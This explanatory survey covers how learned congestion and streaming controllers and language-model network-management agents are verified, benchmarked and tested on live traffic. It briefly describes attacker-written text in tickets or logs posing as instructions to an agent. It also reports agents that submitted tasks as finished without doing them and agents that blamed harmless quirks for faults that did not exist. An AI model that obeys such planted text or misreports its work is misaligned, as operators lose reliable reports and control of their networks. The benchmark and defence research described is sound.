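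They tested the trained controllers on 22 bandwidth traces and cut the range of delays into 50 pieces at every step.

| Rule | Pieces certified, Orca | Pieces certified, C3 | Steps with all 50 pieces certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: do not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: do not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

Across different kinds of traces and queue sizes, C3 had every piece certified for the robustness rule on 44 to 70 per cent of steps, compared with less than 5 per cent for Orca.

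C3 is clearly ahead, but it has not been proved to always keep its rules. On roughly 30 to 50 per cent of steps, the performance rule was at least partly unproved, and the figures do not separate real violations from cases where the computed range was too loose to prove the rule. Part of C3's lead may also come from being easier to verify, since its training rewarded narrow computed ranges as well as good behaviour. The proofs cover only inputs near the states that the tests reached, because only the delay readings varied, while throughput, loss and the other inputs stayed at their measured values. The results come from two C3 models, one trained for each property, and there are no results for a single model trained on both.

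The training changed how C3 behaved on the link. Its 95th-percentile queueing delay (the level exceeded by only 5 per cent of measurements) was 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's when the queue could hold as much data as the path, and 29 to 78 per cent lower when it could hold five times as much. C3 also used slightly more of the link than Orca with the smaller queues. With the larger queues, it used 7.5 per cent less on links with highly variable bandwidth, because it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. Compared with BBR, C3 had 12 to 37 per cent less delay and reached 92 to 98 per cent of BBR's utilisation.

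Raising the verifier's weight from 0.25 to 0.75 cut delay by a further 42 per cent and utilisation by 10 per cent, so adjusting the weight is another way to trade utilisation for lower delay. The checks made training almost five times slower, but they add no computation when the finished controller runs, because it does not need the certificates to choose a window.

An independent test by Chen and colleagues did not reproduce the lower delay. In their undisturbed runs, packets queued for an average of 19 milliseconds with Canopy and 4 with Orca, though Canopy also used more of the link. Chen and colleagues may have used the Canopy model trained for robustness, which has no rule about keeping queues short.

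### Wider rules and more unknowns

Many of whiRL's rules apply only in a narrow set of conditions, because an engineer has to know the right action to write them. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write rules without knowing the right action. Its tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same neural network whose inputs differ slightly. For instance, one rule for Pensieve is that a rise in measured throughput, with everything else unchanged, must not lead to a much lower video quality.

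Pensieve has six quality levels, and a drop of three or more levels violates the rule. Six pairs of choices do this, such as the highest level before the rise and the lowest after it. For each pair, a solver has ten minutes to look for inputs that produce it. The result is "unsafe" if the solver finds such inputs, "safe" if it proves that none exist, and "unknown" if time runs out.

The solvers settled most of the queries when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but left a larger share undecided over the full range. The narrower ranges cover only a small part of the input space. Pensieve has 25 inputs, six of which describe the available bitrates. Even if only the other 19 vary, the middle 60 per cent of each range contains less than 0.01 per cent of all combinations, and the middle 80 per cent contains under 2 per cent. Many of the excluded combinations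 could never occur, but an engineer would most want a proof for the extremes, which are also excluded.

Smaller neural networks were easier to check. A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,000 and left about 45 per cent fewer queries unanswered. Using two solvers also helped, because about 60 per cent of the settled queries for the larger version were solved by only one of them. After further training, a controller could break some rules that the solvers had proved it would keep, so every retrained model needs a new proof.

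The most alarming counterexample came from CMARS, a learned system that shares out radio capacity in mobile networks. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one group of users' allocation from 3 to 29 of about 30 units. Ordinary measurement noise could cause such a jump. For networks of this size, the check takes little effort compared with the trouble it could prevent.

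### What a certificate leaves out

A controller that never changed its window would satisfy both of C3's properties, because it would never grow the window when delay was high, shrink it when delay was low, or react to a wrong reading. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network with a constant output would also satisfy their own rules, which they call safety checks, not guarantees of effectiveness. A certificate is therefore useful only for a controller that already performs well, and it does not cover harms that nobody wrote a rule against.

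Rules about single steps also miss failures that build up over time. Sage took more than nine seconds to regain half its window after a drop in bandwidth, and it could have obeyed a rule against shrinking the window throughout that recovery by adding one packet at a time. C3 cannot express a rule such as "use most of the link within a second". Such a rule depends on how the link responds to each decision, and Yang and colleagues note that modelling those responses usually requires strong assumptions. whiRL can check sequences of decisions, but its running times show that these sequences quickly become too long to check.

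A controller that keeps its rule may still do badly when flows compete. Suppose a certified flow shares a link with one that uses Cubic, which keeps sending faster until packets are lost. The queue stays long, so the certified flow is not allowed to enlarge its window, however small its share of the link. Keeping the rule could therefore starve it of bandwidth. Training is unlikely to reveal this problem if it never includes a competing flow. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports that Aurora was trained with one sender, one receiver and one link. Chen and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which learned controllers often shared bandwidth unfairly.

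The proof is also limited to the neural network's formula, but the software around that formula affects how packets are sent. The Linux faults that stalled BBR would also have stalled a certified controller that triggered them.

A certificate relies on the controller's measurements, which can be wrong. If a connection starts when the queue is already full, the sender may record a minimum round-trip time of 70 milliseconds when the true minimum is 40. If it later measures 75 milliseconds, it will calculate a queueing delay of 5 milliseconds instead of 35. If 5 milliseconds counts as low under C3's performance rule, the controller must not shrink its window, and obeying the rule prolongs the congestion. The robustness rule covers errors of up to 5 per cent in the delay reading, but this error is far larger.

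### Two results on 5 per cent noise

Two tests of how small errors affect Orca gave results that seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 per cent to Orca's reading of queueing delay. On one artificial trace, Orca kept its window small while the queue was nearly empty, leaving much of the link unused. Across all the traces, the errors lowered Orca's utilisation by up to 18 per cent, but they lowered the utilisation of the model trained for robustness by at most 2 per cent. Chen and colleagues tested Orca with their program CCLab, in which an adversary chose errors of up to 5 per cent, and these lowered its average utilisation by less than one percentage point.

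CCLab corrupted the minimum round-trip time, while the other test corrupted the queueing delay, so a 5 per cent change is a different disturbance in each.

Averaging could account for much of the remaining difference. CCLab's figure is a mean over 14 traces. If Orca had lost 12 points on one trace and nothing on the other 13, the mean would have fallen by about as much as it did. Yang and colleagues also saw noise improve Orca by accident on some traces where Orca had been doing badly, and such gains offset losses in an average.

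CCLab's penalty for short queues also discouraged its adversary from causing the failure that Yang and colleagues found, in which Orca leaves the link idle with an almost empty queue.

Queueing delay matters as well as utilisation. With 5 per cent noise in the same CCLab test, Orca's 95th-percentile delay rose by about half, from 12.5 to 19 milliseconds, while Canopy's rose from 45.5 to 46.6. Someone downloading a file would not notice Orca's increase, but an operator who carries calls should check the slowest packets and the worst trace before deciding that this much noise is harmless.

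Orca received almost no robustness certificates, which is consistent with both results. When a 5 per cent measurement error moves the window by 2 per cent, it breaks the rule but barely affects performance on most links.

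## Testing language models that manage networks

The proofs for small controllers need a short list of numerical inputs and the neural network's formula. An engineer has neither for a general language model that reads a complaint and rewrites a router's settings, because the input can be any text and a rented model's weights and prompts are hidden. Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS for this situation. The model's mistakes can also spread further, because a wrong line in a router's configuration, the file that sets how it handles traffic, can cut off sites unrelated to the request.

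The provider can also replace the model. In a repair test described below, GPT-5.2 restored more broken behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but also broke more behaviour that had been working. If a provider made that switch, its operators would face a different risk without changing anything themselves.

A language model's configuration changes are easier to check than a congestion controller's decisions, because a configuration is text that ordinary software can check before it takes effect. An operator can therefore check each proposed change without understanding the model.

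### From a request to a change

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on emulated networks of several routers. The following example is invented but resembles one of its tasks.

Router A can reach a branch office through router B in two hops or through router C in three. The routers use RIP, an old protocol that selects the route with the fewest hops, so A sends the traffic through B. An operator writes, "Send traffic for the branch office through C."

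1. The agent reads A's configuration and its current routes.
2. It adds a rule to A that makes routes learned from B count as two hops longer, but only for addresses on a list. The list contains the branch office's addresses. B's route now counts as four hops and C's as three.
3. It waits while the routers exchange updates.
4. It runs a diagnostic command and sees that A now uses C.
5. It submits the result, and hidden tests check how the network behaves.

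On a live network, a check of the proposed configuration, and perhaps an engineer's approval, would come before the rule reached the router.

A test that checks only whether the branch office's traffic goes through C would pass at least two faulty versions of the rule. In one, the list matches every address, so A also moves other offices' traffic to C wherever C's route is at most one hop longer. In the other, the rule adds 14 hops instead of two, so B's route counts as 16, which RIP treats as unreachable. Everything works until C fails, and then the branch office loses its connection even though the path through B is intact.

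### When the agent says it has finished

Liu and colleagues built 96 task templates and made five versions of each, varying details such as addresses and interfaces. Each agent had 20 turns per task. The last two columns below are calculated from their published rates. "Thinking" is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Tasks passed | Runs the agent submitted as finished | Share of those that were wrong |
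|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking off | 85.2% | 76% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, thinking on | 73.8% | 87% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking on | 79.4% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 42.1% | 79% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 9.4% | 55% | 83% |

The last column matters most to an operator who plans to act on what the agent reports. Some agents reached a correct configuration but ran out of turns before submitting it, so the best agent passed more tasks than it submitted.

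DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed worse with thinking enabled, partly because it sometimes sent several actions in one turn when the interface accepted only one. After the error message, it submitted the task without having configured anything. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular settings and tools, and an operator who changes any of them should test again.

The best agent passed 96.1 per cent of the individual checks but only 85.2 per cent of the tasks, because a task fails if any of its checks fails. Passing a task doesn't show that the agent avoided harming the rest of the network, because Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted effects only where the request explicitly prohibited something. They acknowledge that a passing configuration could leak routes or break connections elsewhere.

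### Repairing one thing and breaking another

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) measure that damage. They generated correct configurations for real network layouts, then inserted one to eight faults. The 231 resulting cases average 86 routers and 16,100 lines of configuration, and the largest has 754 routers. The model receives the layout, the faulty files and a list of the requirements the network now violates, and proposes its edits in a single answer.

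A program called Batfish then works out where every router would send traffic under the edited configuration. The requirements are statements such as "router A can reach these addresses" or "traffic from A to these addresses passes through B". If F is the number of violated requirements that the model repaired, U the number it left violated and R the number of previously satisfied ones it broke, then

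fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R).

Suppose a fault causes a network to violate 100 requirements. The model fixes 80 of these violations but introduces 25 new ones, leaving 45. Its fix score is 80/125, or 64 per cent, and its regression rate is 25/125, or 20 per cent.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Cases fully repaired with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
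| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2, with less than half the regression rate. But a low regression rate means little by itself, because a model that changed nothing would have a regression rate and a fix score of zero. The small model GPT-OSS-20B had a regression rate of 2.0 per cent, but its fix score was 1.7 per cent.

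Models were better at finding faults than at repairing them. GPT-5.2 scored 76.5 per cent for identifying the faulty routers. When a case had several faults, the models usually named real ones but often stopped before finding them all.

These figures are far below the 85.2 per cent in *NetConfArena*, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The repair cases involve much larger networks, do not let the model try again after it sees the effect of an edit, and count damage anywhere in the network. In one respect they are easier than real work, because the model gets a complete list of what is broken, while an operator often starts with only a complaint.

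### What a configuration verifier catches

A program like Batfish can also check a change before anyone applies it. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same 231 cases in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*. They gave models up to 30 steps to open files, edit a working copy and undo mistakes. In some runs, the models could also call the verifier at any point.

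| Model and set-up | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, tools but no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools and verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools but no verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools and verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |

Both models broke less when they had the verifier. GPT-5 mini also repaired less, and Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made it more cautious. But it repaired the most when it had the verifier and didn't have to spend steps fetching files, so greater safety doesn't have to mean fewer repairs.

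The verifier used the same requirements as the final scoring, so an agent that checked its final version would have seen every remaining regression. But agents did not have to check their work or act on the result, and if they ran out of steps, their unfinished work was still scored. An operator can enforce the check by having the software that applies changes run the verifier and reject any change that breaks a requirement.

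In the example with routers A, B and C, the verifier would show that the list is too broad, because traffic for other offices would move from B to C. It would also report that the branch office's traffic had moved, so someone has to state which differences the operator wanted.

The verifier would miss the rule that adds 14 hops, because the traffic takes the same path as under the correct rule while C is working. To find that error, it would have to repeat the calculation with C switched off. Protogeros and colleagues test only one state of the network, though they note that other verifiers can cover link failures.

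A check of this kind, like a controller's certificate, covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. It may show that the path through C exists, but not that C's link has room for the extra traffic. Asadli and colleagues add that static checks cannot diagnose brief faults, such as those that occur while routers are still exchanging updates, and that the verifier's model of the network is sometimes inaccurate. A router whose software behaves differently from that model can misbehave under a configuration that passed the check.

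### Plans that are hard to check

A choice of hardware and software is harder to check than a configuration, because a realistic trial may require building the system. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to list, with references, the requirements, limits and benefits of 11 software systems and five pieces of data-centre hardware. They then compared its answers with an expert's.

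The model made no errors about hardware. For software, 20 of its 45 statements were wrong (the paper gives the failure rate as 43 per cent), and it left out 22 properties that the expert had listed. It also found 14 correct properties that the expert had missed. The model probably did better on hardware because hardware has specification sheets, while facts about software are scattered across blogs and forums. In one case, the model found a conflict between particular versions of two programs and stated that the programs could not work together.

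Language models also tended to repeat the documentation's defaults. When Sahu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a design that was easy to deploy, its design used Docker to run the application's components, as the documentation recommended, although the rest of the design no longer supported Docker directly. The design still used Docker when they changed the priority to low delay. They compared these one-shot designs with the output of their own planning tool, but the comparison favours the tool because experts had already encoded the relevant facts for it. The errors in the model's statements are better evidence than this comparison, and they suggest using a model to gather facts for an expert to check.

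### Why tests need new cases

Liu and colleagues drew their tasks from vendor manuals, public tutorials and shared exercises. A language model may have been trained on the same pages, including the solutions, and could score well by recalling the answers. Changing the addresses and router names makes a memorised answer harder to reuse, but Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't create a different kind of problem.

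*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates new test cases for every evaluation. The tasks cover planning data-centre capacity, repairing routing faults and correcting the rules that control which parts of an online shop may communicate. For repair tasks, it inserts a hidden fault into a healthy network and accepts any solution that restores the original behaviour. It also checks safety after every step, so an agent that deletes a running service on the way to a correct result fails the safety test. A check of only the final state might miss the interruption.

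The five agents tested got 24 per cent of the tasks right on average, and none reached 60 per cent. They ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, which date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

The method can also produce as many cases as a comparison needs. If an agent's true success rate is 40 per cent, a test with 150 cases has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 percentage points, while one with 2,000 cases has a margin of about 2. On the online-shop tasks, two agents looked about equally safe after 150 cases, but after 2,000 one was noticeably less safe.

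A developer can train for a test even if its cases are new. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated planning tasks, and it got more than 96 per cent right at all three levels of difficulty. A model trained only on the middle level got every task right at that level but failed on the hardest. Anyone with the generator could raise a score this way without making the model much better at other network tasks. An operator can guard against this by adding unpublished faults from its own network to the test.

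### Wrong tickets and planted text

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on diagnosis, using 234 tasks based on real maintenance cases, with recorded responses from several makers' devices. Most of the team works for Huawei, which sells network equipment. An agent running GPT-5.5 found the full root cause in 47.6 per cent of the fault cases and reconstructed the traffic's path correctly in 88.0 per cent of the path tasks. In the fault cases, it ran only 52 per cent of the diagnostic commands on the experts' list, which matters because an engineer who has to approve a repair needs evidence as well as an answer. Some of the shortfall may come from agents taking another valid route, because the scoring required the exact command on the exact device.

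All the fault cases in *CTBench* contain a real fault, but users also report faults that don't exist. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested how three agents handle such reports. They wrote 72 tickets about healthy emulated networks and reworded each one in several ways. Two of the agents, SADE and Claude Code, used the same Claude model, but SADE added a set of troubleshooting guides. The third agent used GPT-5. The table gives the share of completed diagnoses that reported a fault.

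| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of a wrong cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, vague and apologetic | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Non-technical, with no device names or addresses | 34% | 74% | 45% |

Claude Code ran out of turns in 49 per cent of the runs in the last row of the table. With those runs included, it reported a false fault in about 38 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for SADE and 41 per cent for the GPT-5 agent, so the three rates were closer than they appear in the table.

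The agents usually established that the reported symptom was absent, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity to blame. SADE's guides may have made this worse on the technical tickets by giving the agents more things to look for. Confident but wrong claims in tickets did little harm, because the agents could test them. Vague tickets were a bigger problem, because the agents' tools were for examining the network and they couldn't ask the user which office was affected. An agent that could also apply repairs might change a network that was working.

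When a real fault existed but the ticket blamed the wrong device, the average score was 0.957 out of 1, slightly above the 0.932 for accurate tickets. A test with only real faults would therefore have missed the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues' imaginary users are mistaken but not hostile. Tickets, logs and device descriptions can also contain text that an attacker has written to look like an instruction. A language model reads that text alongside the operator's real instructions and may follow it. *FaulT-Bench* does not measure how often this happens. A sensible precaution is to let an agent that reads such text inspect the network but not change it, and to send any change it proposes through a separate check that the text cannot alter.

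### What operators allow

Some large companies already use language models in network operations. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's experience with Confucius, a framework in which several agents work on network-management tasks. Confucius represents a job as a graph of steps, each of which can depend only on earlier steps. Such a graph can include a check between drafting a change and applying it. Asadli and colleagues list Confucius, ByteDance's NetAssistant and Alibaba's BiAn among the systems in production. The description of Confucius comes from Meta itself, so it is weaker evidence of reliability than an outside test would be.

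Deutsche Telekom says it plans to move from separate automation projects towards increasingly autonomous networks, while keeping human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*).

*Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a proposal submitted to the internet's main standards body, rates operators' networks as typically level 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). At those levels, automation mostly follows set policies and reacts to events. A second submission to the same body, *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2025), proposes workflows that enforce human oversight.

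Human approval depends on the reviewer recognising which changes are critical, and the length of a change is not a reliable sign. In Protogeros and colleagues' cases, the faults altered an average of 0.44 per cent of the configuration lines but changed whether 6.8 per cent of the requirements held, and in the worst case almost half of them. An engineer who sees only the edited lines could easily approve such a change. The approval screen should also list which traffic would take a different path and which destinations would become unreachable.

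## Trials on live traffic

Most of the experiments described so far involved no real users. A simulator calculates what a network would do. An emulator runs the real software but sends its packets over an artificial link. In a live trial, the software serves real users over the internet.

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Hundreds of versions tested in days, all under identical conditions | Leaves out any effect that nobody modelled |
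| Emulator | Real code, and conditions that others can recreate | The link and the competing traffic are artificial |
| Live trial | Real networks and real users | Nobody can repeat the conditions, and chance affects the result |

In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) call emulation a middle ground and use it for their own comparison, described below. Researchers have run all three kinds of test on video streaming, sometimes with opposite results.

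### A recorded trace does not react

Streaming simulators usually replay a trace of past download speeds. If the buffer holds b seconds of video, the next segment has size s and lasts T seconds, and the trace gives a speed of c, the simulator calculates

new buffer = max(0, b − s/c) + T.

This assumes that the speed would have been c whatever version the player requested. But a connection takes time to reach full speed, so small downloads look slow. Suppose each download loses 0.4 seconds this way and then runs at 10 Mbps. A player that requested a 1-megabit version waited 0.5 seconds, and the trace records 2 Mbps. A simulator testing a player that requests a 10-megabit version would predict a wait of 5 seconds instead of the true 1.4. If the buffer held four seconds of video, the simulator would report a freeze that would not have happened.

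*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) showed that this error can reverse the ranking of two hand-written streaming algorithms, BBA and BOLA1. In an earlier live trial, video on slow connections had frozen 82 per cent more with BOLA1 than with BBA. The researchers tuned BOLA1 with a simulator that first estimates the hidden state of the network path, then predicts the speed that a different request would have achieved. This simulator predicted that video would freeze about 0.63 times as much with the tuned version as with BBA, while a standard simulator predicted 1.34 times as much. In a new live trial, it froze 0.7 times as much.

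The better simulator still depends on live trials, because it is trained on logs from trials that randomly assign viewers to different algorithms. But it let Alomar and colleagues try more than 150 versions in two days and test only one on real viewers.

Agreement between a simulator and an emulator does not rule out the error. *ReForge* (2026) tests streaming rules revised by a language model, first in a simulator and then in an unmodified browser player whose downloads followed the same traces. Both tests ranked the algorithms in the same order, with the revised rules first and Pensieve last. This is good evidence that the simulator models the player correctly, but neither test could show how the network would have reacted.

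### Puffer: real viewers, assigned at random

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes the most informative live trial of learned streaming, which began in 2019. The researchers built Puffer, a free website that streams live television and assigns each visit to an algorithm at random, without telling the viewer which one. The main trial covered about eight months, 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

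The trial compared five algorithms. BBA chooses quality according to how full the buffer is. MPC predicts the download speed from the last five segments and plans several segments ahead, and RobustMPC is a more cautious version. Pensieve, the learned player from the stress tests, had been trained in a simulator. The team designed the fifth, Fugu, itself. The quality score measures how closely the compressed picture resembles the original.

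| Algorithm | Time frozen | Picture quality | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu (partly learned) | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 33.6 min |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 30.8 min |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 32.1 min |
| Pensieve (learned) | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 31.6 min |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 31.0 min |

In its designers' tests, Pensieve had beaten BBA and both versions of MPC. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than BBA's. It froze slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison put Pensieve at some disadvantage because it was designed for a high bitrate, while the other four schemes used the picture-quality score in their decisions. Its training traces also had different speeds from Puffer's connections, so Yan and colleagues retrained it on traces from Puffer and ran another month-long trial. It improved but remained significantly worse than BBA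 and Fugu, perhaps because the traces still did not change in response to Pensieve's choices.

### How Fugu learned from its own viewers

Fugu uses machine learning only to predict how long each version of a segment would take to arrive. A conventional planner, the same as MPC's, then chooses among the versions. The predictor is a neural network whose inputs are the sizes and download times of the last eight segments, the size of the proposed one and the sender's measurements of the connection, such as its round-trip time. It was trained on Puffer's logs from the previous two weeks. Each prediction can be checked against the actual download time within seconds, so training needs no simulator.

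The network predicts a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, not a single time. The planner then looks for the sequence of versions with the highest expected score, where each segment scores

picture quality − change in quality − 100 × seconds frozen.

Suppose the buffer holds three seconds. A sharp version with a quality of 17 has a 95 per cent chance of taking two seconds to arrive and a 5 per cent chance of taking five. The expected freeze is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 seconds, which subtracts 10 points and leaves 7. A plainer version with a quality of 14 is certain to arrive in time and scores 14, ignoring the change in quality, so the planner requests that one. If the network had predicted only the most likely time, two seconds, the planner would have calculated no risk of a freeze and requested the sharp version. When Yan and colleagues ran such a version of Fugu on Puffer, it froze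 about five times as much.

A copy of Fugu trained in an emulator on recorded traces did worse with real viewers than every other algorithm in the trial. The copy had the same design as the original Fugu, so the source of the training data made the difference.

Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9 per cent longer on average. The whole difference came from visits of more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they do not fully understand it. Puffer ran from a single server in a university data centre, so the results may not apply to a commercial service with servers close to its viewers.

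### Why a short trial cannot rank good algorithms

*Continual learning improves Internet video streaming* (Yan, 2019), the first report on Fugu, used nine days of data from January 2019 and found that Fugu "stalls 5-13x less" than the other four algorithms. In the later eight-month trial, Fugu stalled about 40 per cent less than MPC and slightly more than RobustMPC. The results may differ because Fugu was by then trained on two weeks of data instead of one, but a few unlucky viewers can also distort a short trial.

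A rough calculation shows how. Only 24,328 of the 637,189 streams froze at all, for 7.9 days in total, or an average of 28 seconds per affected stream. Averaged over all streams, that is 1.07 seconds. The 95 per cent margin of error, as a share of the average, is

1.96 × standard deviation ÷ (average × √n),

where n is the number of streams per algorithm. If every affected stream froze for exactly 28 seconds, the standard deviation over all streams would be 5.4 seconds. Now suppose instead that 98 per cent of the affected streams froze for 10 seconds and 2 per cent for about 15 minutes. The average is still 28 seconds, but the standard deviation is about 25.

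| Streams per algorithm | Margin, all freezes equal | Margin, a few very long freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±14% | ±65% |
| 127,000 (about Puffer's number) | ±3% | ±13% |

In the smaller trial, only about four streams would have a 15-minute freeze, but they would account for nearly two-thirds of the frozen time. If by chance one algorithm had two such streams and another had six, the second would look far worse even if the algorithms were identical.

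The long freezes in this example are invented, but the result is realistic. Yan and colleagues estimated the real margins by repeatedly resampling the recorded streams, and found them to be ±13 to ±21 per cent with at least 2.5 years of video per algorithm. The margin for the difference between two algorithms is about 1.4 times as wide, so two algorithms that truly differ by 15 per cent could finish in either order. According to Yan's slides for *Learning in situ*, reliably measuring a 20 per cent difference requires two years of video per algorithm. Earlier papers had reported gains of about 3 to 25 per cent from traces or from live tests lasting hours or days.

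Simulators and emulators avoid this noise by giving every algorithm the same conditions. They can detect tiny differences between algorithms, but these may exist only on the traces used.

### Later Puffer data and commercial trials

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day, but could not show that this helped. In *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*, Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) examined almost 900 days of Puffer data. Video froze only 4.17 per cent less with the daily-retrained Fugu than with a copy unchanged since February 2019. In some months it froze half as much with the retrained version, and in others twice as much.

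Dietmüller and colleagues suspected that random samples of recent traffic contained too few unusual cases. Their system, Memento, keeps the rarer examples and retrains only when the stored data have changed enough. In a live trial from October 2022 to July 2023, with 10.8 years of video per version, Memento retrained seven times and froze 14 per cent less than the 2019 copy, with slightly lower picture quality. If Puffer's margins of error shrink with the square root of the viewing time, the margin on that comparison is about ±9 to ±14 per cent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. They also report that Memento's improvement was 3.5 times that of daily retraining, but the two figures come from different years and mostly different viewers.

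Large companies can measure much smaller effects. According to the 2019 draft of *Learning in situ*, Pensieve's designers tested a similar system on Facebook's video traffic for a week, and it raised the bitrate by 1.6 per cent. Even with 30 million streams, the test detected no change in freezing.

*Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes a ten-day trial of LingXi, a system that adjusts one setting of an existing streaming algorithm for each user. The trial covered 8 per cent of a commercial service's traffic. For the first five days, two groups used the old fixed settings, which showed how much the groups already differed. LingXi then adjusted the setting in one group. After correction for the initial difference, time spent frozen fell by 1.287 per cent, with a standard error of 0.103, and the bitrate rose by 0.103 per cent.

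The reduction is large enough relative to its error that it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a viewer who used to lose ten seconds to freezing would still lose about 9.9. Whether that justifies a learned component depends on what it costs to run and how badly it can fail. The existing algorithm still makes the decisions, which helps limit how badly LingXi can fail.

### Fairness to other people's traffic

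A test of a congestion controller also has to measure its effect on other users of the link. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the Aurora controller, warned of one possible harm. If Aurora trained alongside ordinary TCP traffic, it might learn to cause packet loss on purpose, because TCP would then slow down and free up capacity.

Giacomoni and Parisis had found that Aurora performed poorly when several flows competed. Mazilu and colleagues extended that work to Orca, Sage and Astraea, a learned controller whose reward includes fairness. They also tested Vivace, which adjusts its rate by trial and error without a neural network, and compared all four with Cubic and BBR version 3. The experiments took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows, mostly on an emulated 100 Mbps link. The results depended strongly on how much data the queue could hold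 relative to the path itself.

| Controller | Against Cubic, short queue (0.2 times the path) | Against Cubic, long queue (4 times the path) |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | Takes nearly everything | Usually gets the smaller share |
| Sage | Usually takes more, but varies widely between runs | Gives up most of the link |
| Astraea | Fairly even with one Cubic flow; at least 10 times the average share with many | Gives up most of the link |
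| BBR version 3 | Takes most of the link | Fairly even at long round-trip times |

When the queue could hold as much data as the path, Orca kept most of the link if it started before Cubic. The two flows ended up with similar shares if Cubic started first, because Orca had never run on the empty link and so underestimated the available bandwidth.

Two flows using the same controller did not always share capacity evenly either. With that middle-sized queue, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice as much as the other, while Cubic was much fairer. Astraea was very fair within the range of conditions it was trained on, but not when both flows had longer round-trip times. Its designers had reported almost perfect sharing, but Mazilu and colleagues found that the published set-up files switched on fair queueing, which makes the link divide capacity evenly. That setting may have produced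 some of the fairness credited to Astraea.

The learned controllers also adapted poorly when bandwidth and base delay both changed every ten seconds. Cubic did best, and Astraea used less than half of the available bandwidth. Chen and colleagues found that Orca followed changes in bandwidth well, but they had kept the base delay fixed. Learned controllers often treat any rise above the shortest delay they have measured as a sign of a queue, so they slow down even when the path has only become longer. The learned controllers did better than Cubic and BBR when the link dropped up to 5 per cent of packets at random, because Cubic and BBR cut their rates sharply and the learned controllers did not.

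Designers can reduce unfairness to a limited extent. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) compares three changes to Aurora, and the best reached 0.876 on Jain's fairness index, where 1 means equal shares. If two flows shared a link, that score would mean that one got about 2.2 times as much throughput as the other. Total throughput stayed within 1 per cent of the original Aurora's. Stronger incentives for fairness sometimes made the result worse.

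### What a live trial misses

A trial can easily miss a rare failure. Fugu served 132,621 of the streams in Puffer's main analysis. If some condition made it fail badly in one stream in 100,000, there was about a 27 per cent chance that the condition never occurred in the trial. In a service with ten million streams a day, it would occur about a hundred times a day. Adversarial traces can expose some of these failures beforehand.

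A live test may also fail to exercise the most important part of the algorithm. Mazilu and colleagues point out that Orca's designers sent a single flow over long internet paths, and that it is unclear whether the flow encountered any congestion.

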